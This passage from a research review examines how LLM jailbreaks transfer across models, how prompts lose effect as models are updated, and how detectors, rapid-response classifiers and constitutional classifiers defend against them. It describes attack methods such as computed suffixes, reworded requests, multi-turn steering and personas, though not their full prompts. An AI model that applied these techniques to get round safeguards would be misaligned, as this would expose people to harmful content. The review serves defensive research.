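With ten models, the index is 0.1 for a method that works equally well on all of them and 1 for a method that works on only one. Dividing 1 by the index gives a rough count of the models a method works on. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a template with a computed string, has an index of 0.16, which corresponds to about six models. This matches its results on individual models, which were at least 91% on six and at most 5% on the other four.

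The methods that combined high success with low concentration mostly used human-designed strategies or conversations of several messages. ReNeLLM, which rewords the request and embeds it in another task, averaged 67% success, and ActorBreaker, which uses several messages, averaged 61%. Xu and colleagues suggest that such strategies exploit all these models' shared tendency to be helpful and follow instructions, an explanation close to the idea of competing objectives.

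A jailbreak method may write a new prompt for each model, so it can work on many models even if no single prompt does. To test whether individual prompts transfer, the researchers also created prompts on four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and sent them to three open-weight targets. The table shows nine of the 13 methods, and its last column divides success on the target by success on the source.

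| Method | Form of the prompt | Revised using the source's replies or internal signals? | Average success on targets | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Template with a computed string | Yes | 43% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasive prose | No | 36% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Reworded request inside another task | Yes | 32% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Conversation over several messages | Yes | 31% | 0.62 |
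| PAIR | Prose written by a model | Yes | 28% | 1.34 |
| CodeAttacker | Request laid out as code | No | 18% | 0.42 |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | Yes | 11% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Variants of ready-made templates | Yes | 8% | 0.31 |
| CipherChat | Cipher | No | 4% | 0.14 |

The ratio is easy to misread because it counts every prompt written for the source, including those that failed there, and does not depend on whether the same prompts worked on both models. In the bakery example, the ratio is 30/40 = 0.75 for the well-protected rival and 60/40 = 1.5 for the poorly protected one, even though the source result did not help predict the result for the poorly protected rival.

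PAP's prompts aren't tailored to any model, so its ratio of 0.90 mainly shows that PAP worked almost as well on the targets as on the sources. It doesn't mean that 90% of the prompts that succeeded on a source also worked on the targets.

The benchmark also didn't test a fixed persona such as DAN, which Xu and colleagues include in their survey but not among the 13 methods they ran. The closest method they tested is probably GPTFuzzer, which makes variants of existing templates. Its prompts succeeded on only 8% of attempts against the targets.

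### From strong models to weak ones

For three methods (PAIR, DrAttack and Flip, which reorders the text), the average ratio was above 1, so prompts worked better on average on the targets than on the models they were written for. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source model has better safety training. A prompt that fails against a strong model may still work on a weaker one. The researchers warn that attackers with access to advanced models could use those models to prepare jailbreaks for less protected ones.

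This is plausible, but the averages exaggerate it. DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a 10% success rate on a target would give a ratio of 4. One source with such a low success rate can raise the average ratio above 1 even if prompts from the other three sources transfer badly.

Ball and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry with computed suffixes. Suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 1B, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. But suffixes in general worked well on Qwen, so this result doesn't show that a more resistant source model produces better suffixes. Showing that would require comparing Llama's suffixes with those from a less resistant model on the same target.

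Transfer from large models to small ones may also help defenders. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, used three automated methods to write jailbreaks for three large models, then sent them to six models with at most about a billion parameters. Transfer rates varied widely, but the jailbreaks often drew at least a few unsafe responses out of 20 from a small model, whereas ordinary questions almost never did. The researchers therefore built a filter that has a small model draft several answers to each prompt and blocks the prompt if too many are unsafe. The filter let through about 32% fewer jailbreaks on average than a classifier that reads only the prompt, though the benefit varied a great deal. It was just as accurate on harmless prompts.

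The filter can be useful without showing that the jailbreaks themselves transferred. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary problem-solving questions, which differ from them in subject as well as framing. A very small model may respond unsafely to a harmful request however it is worded. Sending it the same requests without a jailbreak would provide the missing baseline.

### The dispute over computed suffixes

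In 2023, Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco. According to a summary by Cai and colleagues, these suffixes succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model. Vicuna may have been an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5 because its developers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, much as the student models in the later experiment were trained to imitate a target's answers.

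Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested suffixes on 13 open models and found "poor and inconsistent transfer". The first version, from 2024, was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, with "universal" meaning that they work across models, not across requests. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were much more resistant than models trained only on sample answers, so how well suffixes seem to transfer may depend on which kind of model researchers target.

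Ball and colleagues nevertheless described the transfer of suffixes as "empirically well-established" in 2025. One of them, Zico Kolter, was also an author of the 2023 paper. The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. Ball and colleagues showed that some suffixes from a very large set worked on other models, while Meade and colleagues showed that one can't count on this for a given pair of models. An attacker who can compute and try thousands of suffixes needs only a few to transfer, but a single suffix copied from a paper probably won't work.

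### Whether readable prompts transfer better

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) rates handwritten jailbreak prompts "low" on transferability, contrary to the reputation of natural-language jailbreaks for transferring well. It rates computed strings and automatically written prose "moderate", and the new method it proposes "high". These ratings come from an introductory table that gives no success rates. The detailed analysis behind the paper's explanation of transferability covers a computed suffix and a PAIR prompt, but no handwritten prompt, so the "low" rating is weak evidence that handwritten prompts transfer poorly.

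Lin and colleagues studied why jailbreaks fail to transfer by removing parts of a prompt one at a time and measuring how much each removal changed the model's reading of the user's intent. In their example, a suffix computed on Llama 2 7B accounted for 63% of the total effect on that model but only 35% on the 13-billion-parameter version. The harmful words therefore had more influence on the larger model, which refused. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning the search had tuned the suffix to details of one model's weights.

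The text that PAIR had added was ordinary prose, but its influence also fell, from 67% to 43%. This is a single example, but it suggests that readability doesn't protect a prompt from overfitting. It may matter more whether someone tuned the prompt to one model. A handwritten persona based on a general idea of how characters talk would lose less of its effectiveness on another model than one that forum users revised for months against ChatGPT.

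Some experiments described earlier are consistent with this. Personas that GPT-4 wrote without testing them on any target worked on models from three developers, and the Wharton group's cues about who was asking raised compliance just as widely. Results for verse varied by developer, from working well to hardly working at all. But these experiments measured success rates on each model separately, so they don't show whether the same prompts worked on different models.

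The best direct comparison is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test of past-tense rewordings against suffixes computed on Vicuna. The rewordings worked much better than the suffixes on GPT-4o, but no better on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers Vicuna had been trained to imitate. The test covered only one kind of rewording and suffixes from one source, on models from 2024 or earlier.

In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, LLM-Adaptive, which includes a computed string, had the highest average success rate against the target models. Methods with readable prompts ranged from 36% for PAP to 8% for GPTFuzzer, so the benchmark doesn't show a general advantage for prose.

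Readable prompts probably transfer better than bare computed suffixes to models with good refusal training, especially if the readable prompts haven't been tuned to a single source model. There is no good evidence that handwritten prompts transfer better than prose written by a model, or that personas transfer better than other kinds of prose. Researchers could settle this by choosing readable prompts and suffixes that are equally strong on one source model, testing them with the same requests on several target models, and reporting how much better each kind does than prompts that failed on the source model.

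## How prompts fare as models are updated

Suppose the retired-baker prompt gets the ginger cake recipe today. Next week the bakery adds a filter, and the prompt fails even though the model hasn't changed. Next spring the bakery replaces the model, so the prompt now has to get past both the filter and the new model's training. A customer then changes the retired baker to a disgraced pastry chef and gets the recipe.

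When people say that a jailbreak "no longer works", they may mean that a given prompt fails on a given product, that it fails on the developer's next model, or that a whole type of prompt fails whatever its wording. Most studies test only one of these claims, so studies whose results seem to conflict may have tested different claims.

### Old prompts on newer models

One of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 still worked after more than 240 days online, but the popular ones mostly failed on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released that November.

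Huang and colleagues retested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models. They found that success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a model family, and they attribute the decline to better safety training.

Their test comes close to using a fixed set of prompts. They applied each method to the same 60 harmful questions, and wherever a method needed a model to generate its prompts, they used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini. But newer models may also do well because a method that revises its prompts against GPT-4o mini can tune them to that model's quirks, and those prompts could fail on a later model simply because it is different. Handwritten templates such as DAN avoid this problem, though developers have had since 2023 to train against them. With 60 questions, the worst-case 95% margin of error on each rate is about 13 percentage points, so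 small differences between one model and the next mean little.

Some of the 11 methods use ordinary prose, such as DAN-style templates, nested fiction and past-tense rewording, but others write the request as code or split it into fragments. The overall decline therefore doesn't show how quickly personas in particular lose their effect.

Larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, because they could follow elaborate prompts that confused smaller ones. An old, elaborate prompt could therefore work for the first time after an update makes a model more capable. Such an update would help a simple persona prompt less, because older models could already follow it.

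A prompt may also stop working by chance. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, repeating pretraining changed the set of successful prompts much more than repeating safety training did. If commercial models behave similarly, a prompt is more likely to stop working after a change of base model than after a minor update, even if the developer does nothing to block it. Testing one or two famous prompts can't distinguish these chance failures from the effects of better safety training.

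### The same idea in new words

In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues tested detailed personas on models deployed between 2023 and 2025 and found no sign of a decline in the personas' effectiveness.

| Model | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38 of 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39 of 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 2 |
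| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 2 |

The researchers created new personas to suit the requests, by hand for four of these models and with another model's help for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Because they didn't reuse one prompt across the models, the results show that this type of prompt kept working, but not whether any particular wording did.

They also tried to reproduce an earlier persona method, which used much shorter character descriptions, but the model consistently flagged those prompts as violations of its usage policies. Asking it to play a notorious real person, such as Hitler or Pablo Escobar, didn't work either. So a persona prompt from an old paper may fail on a model that still complies with a newly written one.

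The success rates are probably too high. Collu and colleagues counted an answer as a success even if the model added a warning or discouraged the user from following it, whereas Huang and colleagues required a complete answer to the original question. The four OpenAI and Google models tested on 40 requests were also small or inexpensive versions rather than flagships. Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence because they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%.

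Mismatched generalisation predicts that known templates fail after targeted training while unfamiliar framings still work. Together, the two studies fit this prediction but don't confirm it, because they differ in their judges and requests as well as in whether the prompts were new.

Updates don't always make models safer. Several later Claude models resisted the template that had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the 23-model test, but Franco found Fable 5.1 easier to persuade than Fable 5.

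### Detectors that go out of date

Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate detector is much cheaper to update and lets a developer block a prompt without changing the model. A prompt can therefore stop working even though the product appears unchanged.

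One study tested how quickly jailbreak detectors become outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector based on a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week, treating its own decisions about the latest messages as correct. This worked as well as having people label every message. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, the detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining and 0.3% with it.

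Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. At these rates, the unchanged detector would miss 42 jailbreaks a day and the retrained one would miss three. Each would also flag about 1,000 harmless messages. If the threshold allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, each would flag about 10,000 harmless messages a day, or ten for every jailbreak.

A detector can learn from its own decisions only if jailbreaks change gradually, so that each week's new prompts are similar enough to old ones for it to recognise. To see what happens when they aren't, Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two automated methods that weren't in its training data. It caught only 14% of the successful prompts with computed suffixes and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

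For such cases they built a second system, which tests what a suspicious prompt does rather than how it is worded. If a message has drawn a harmful reply, the system replaces the harmful request with ten others and sends the results to a small model. It reports a jailbreak if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm. In the bakery example, it would keep the story about the retired baker but ask for the bread, the pies and the biscuits too. The system caught 79% of the successful suffix prompts and 51% of those from AutoDAN, but it did worse than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks.

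The unchanged detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the final month, so most jailbreaks in the data from the end of 2023 must have looked much like those from the beginning. But the dataset may exaggerate this continuity. About 3,000 of its jailbreaks are simulated uses of just 76 prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Piet and colleagues assumed that half of users choose prompts with the most votes overall and half choose those gaining votes fastest. Votes accumulate, so old favourites stay in the sample even if real users have abandoned them. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it.

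### Blocking a type after one example

A developer can start responding to a new jailbreak before collecting hundreds of examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence could learn from one example of each of six jailbreak methods. Most of these methods, including PAIR and one that gradually steers a conversation over several messages, can produce readable text, but one uses ciphers.

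The researchers asked a language model to write 1,000 imitations of each method, spread across different harmful requests. They trained an input classifier on these imitations and on harmless messages, then placed it in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The attacks' average success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts that used the same methods, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants that the classifier hadn't seen.

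Most of the benefit came from the imitations. The average success rate across familiar and unfamiliar prompts was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full set. An alternative defence that searched for text patterns did well on familiar prompts but lost more of its effectiveness on variants. A persona prompt is easy to vary because its author can change the character's name, history and manner of speaking without changing the idea.

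Training on imitations of one jailbreak can thus block much more than its exact wording. But the unfamiliar variants were fairly similar to the originals. Some used a different cipher, more examples or deliberate misspellings, and none used an entirely new kind of character or story. The factor of 15 therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a persona unlike any in its training data.

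The classifier had only a small effect on harmless messages, whereas over-refusal rose sharply when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo itself against past-tense questions. Their harmless messages were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, though, while Peng and colleagues used ordinary chatbot conversations.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak in time. Peng and colleagues assume the developer can identify successful attacks by reviewing conversations afterwards. Such a review may be good enough if an attacker needs many exchanges to do any damage, but it comes too late if a single answer can do it. They also warn that attackers who know how the defence works might design prompts to evade it.

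### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic can build its constitutional classifiers without first seeing a jailbreak succeed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry but prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals.

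A language model without safety training then writes examples of both permitted and prohibited requests and answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these, or wrap them in known jailbreaks, to make the examples more varied. The researchers use the results to train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. They can adapt the system to a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

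The output classifier is especially relevant to personas because a customer can disguise the request in many ways, but the finished recipe has to contain the ingredients and quantities. After every token, the classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the baker's small talk might score 0.02, the first mention of ginger 0.1 and the first exact quantity 0.7. The customer would see the small talk, but the answer would stop at the quantity. The input classifier blocks requests for coded answers that the output classifier might miss.

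Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty programme. It invited 405 people to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. No participant got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gave, and none got more than six with a similar level of detail.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. The total combines many people's work, averaging only about 12 hours per invited person, so it isn't equivalent to one skilled attacker working for months. An apparent universal jailbreak in one report exploited an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

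The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, which refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, not on this version.

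*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor, which reads an answer together with the conversation that led to it rather than in isolation. An answer that looks harmless on its own can be harmful in context, for example if the user has told the model that "flour" stands for something else.

To reduce computing, a lightweight classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a more computationally intensive one. If the first check uses one unit of computing, the second uses 100, and one conversation in a hundred looks suspicious, the average is 1 + 100/100 = 2 units per conversation, instead of 100 for running the second check every time. The new system also uses probes, which need little extra computing because they read the model's activations.

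| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours (estimated) | Over 1,700 hours |
| Result of human testing | No one got all ten answers at half the detail of an unprotected model | No one got all eight answers at comparable detail to an unprotected model |
| Refusals in real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more than without classifiers | 40 times less than the new design's own baseline classifier |

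The figures in the two columns use different measures. The factor of 40, for instance, compares the finished system with a simpler version of the new classifier, not with the system from 2025. Anthropic also produced all of these results for its own product.

Neither project reports success rates separately for personas or fiction. The output classifier doesn't need to recognise the story, so it should probably handle unfamiliar personas better than a detector that only reads prompts. But the classifier covers only the subjects in its constitution, so a persona that gets the model to write insults could keep working for years on a product that strongly resists questions about weapons.

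### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models, often with the developers' cooperation. In a December 2025 talk, Davies, who leads this work, used the time his team needed to find a universal jailbreak as a rough measure of how hard a model's safeguards are to break. The team needed ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later.

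The ten-minute jailbreak was a public one that the team already knew. Breaking the newer model took much longer, which suggests that copying a known attack was no longer enough. Davies doesn't name the models or say whether they came from the same company, so we can't attribute the whole difference to one developer's updates. He also doesn't say whether either attack used a persona.

Within a single model, the time also varied by subject. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A company's report of strong protection against bioweapons may therefore be accurate even when someone posts an offensive reply from the same model. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

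More capable models weren't necessarily much harder to jailbreak. Davies compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their robustness in a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Robustness rose slightly with GPQA score, but the talk's summary gives an $R^2$ of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. He attributes the larger gains to targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers and additional training.

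The team's success against every model it had tested is compatible with the results of Anthropic's bug bounty, because an experienced team can succeed where hundreds of part-time participants fail. The team had worked with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, finding and reporting attacks for the company to fix. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve. If he is right, plain-language jailbreaks may continue to work on well-protected subjects mainly as part of attacks that an amateur couldn't easily devise.

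### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On June 12 the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

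The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Neither post gives the wording or mentions a persona or a fictional setting, so there is no good reason to count the technique as an example of either.

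Anthropic complied but disagreed with the order. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all leading models from launching. Testers including the US government and AISI had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

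The government's reasoning is less well documented, and Anthropic says the order gave no specific details. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that he hoped the company would fix the problem and the model would return to general release.

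Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a serious failure. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who gets the model to answer one of these requests has bypassed the filter but still hasn't obtained the harmful information it is meant to block. Anthropic places the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 in this minor category, as distinct from narrow jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful behaviour and from universal ones.

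Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of known, simple vulnerabilities, and only its later post mentioned code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic also reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extremely strong.

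The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, the product now notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive restrictions even before the new classifier added more false alarms.

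The fix took less than three weeks, and Anthropic describes it as a change to the classifiers, not the underlying model. Anyone who tested the Amazon technique on "Fable 5" in early June and again in July would therefore have got very different results under the same product name. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% blocked applies to the specific technique in the report, and the company gives no figure for reworded versions.

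Anthropic's proposed severity rating, like the Frontier Model Forum's, depends partly on how easy a jailbreak is to discover. A prompt can therefore be rated more severe after someone posts it on a popular forum, even if the prompt and the model stay the same. Posting the prompt also makes it easier for the developer to find and block.

### The missing test

These studies don't provide enough information to estimate how long a typical persona prompt keeps working, because none of them repeats the same prompts on dated versions of a product over several years. Huang and colleagues compare different models at one time, Piet and colleagues follow prompts over time but not models, and Davies measures how long it takes to find a new attack.

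A better study would start with a large pool of prompts, half public and half private. Every month, researchers would test a sample on the same products and any successors, using the same requests, settings and judge. If only the public prompts stopped working, the developer would probably have trained against known wordings. If both kinds became less effective together, the protection would probably be more general. Prompt writers would also reword prompts that had stopped working, to check whether the underlying idea still worked.

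The researchers would also have to send the requests without a jailbreak, since the developer may have changed which subjects it allows. Putting harmless questions in the same jailbreak prompts would show whether the product had become better at detecting harmful requests or had started refusing every prompt that used a particular persona, such as a retired baker.

The private prompts would be hard to keep private, because sending one to a commercial model reveals it to the developer. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks. The researchers would therefore need some private prompts for each monthly test that they had never sent before. They would also have to record the date of every test and whether a filter blocked the reply, because a developer can change its filters without changing the model's name. And they would have to start before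 the products change, since outsiders usually can't test a version that a company has withdrawn.
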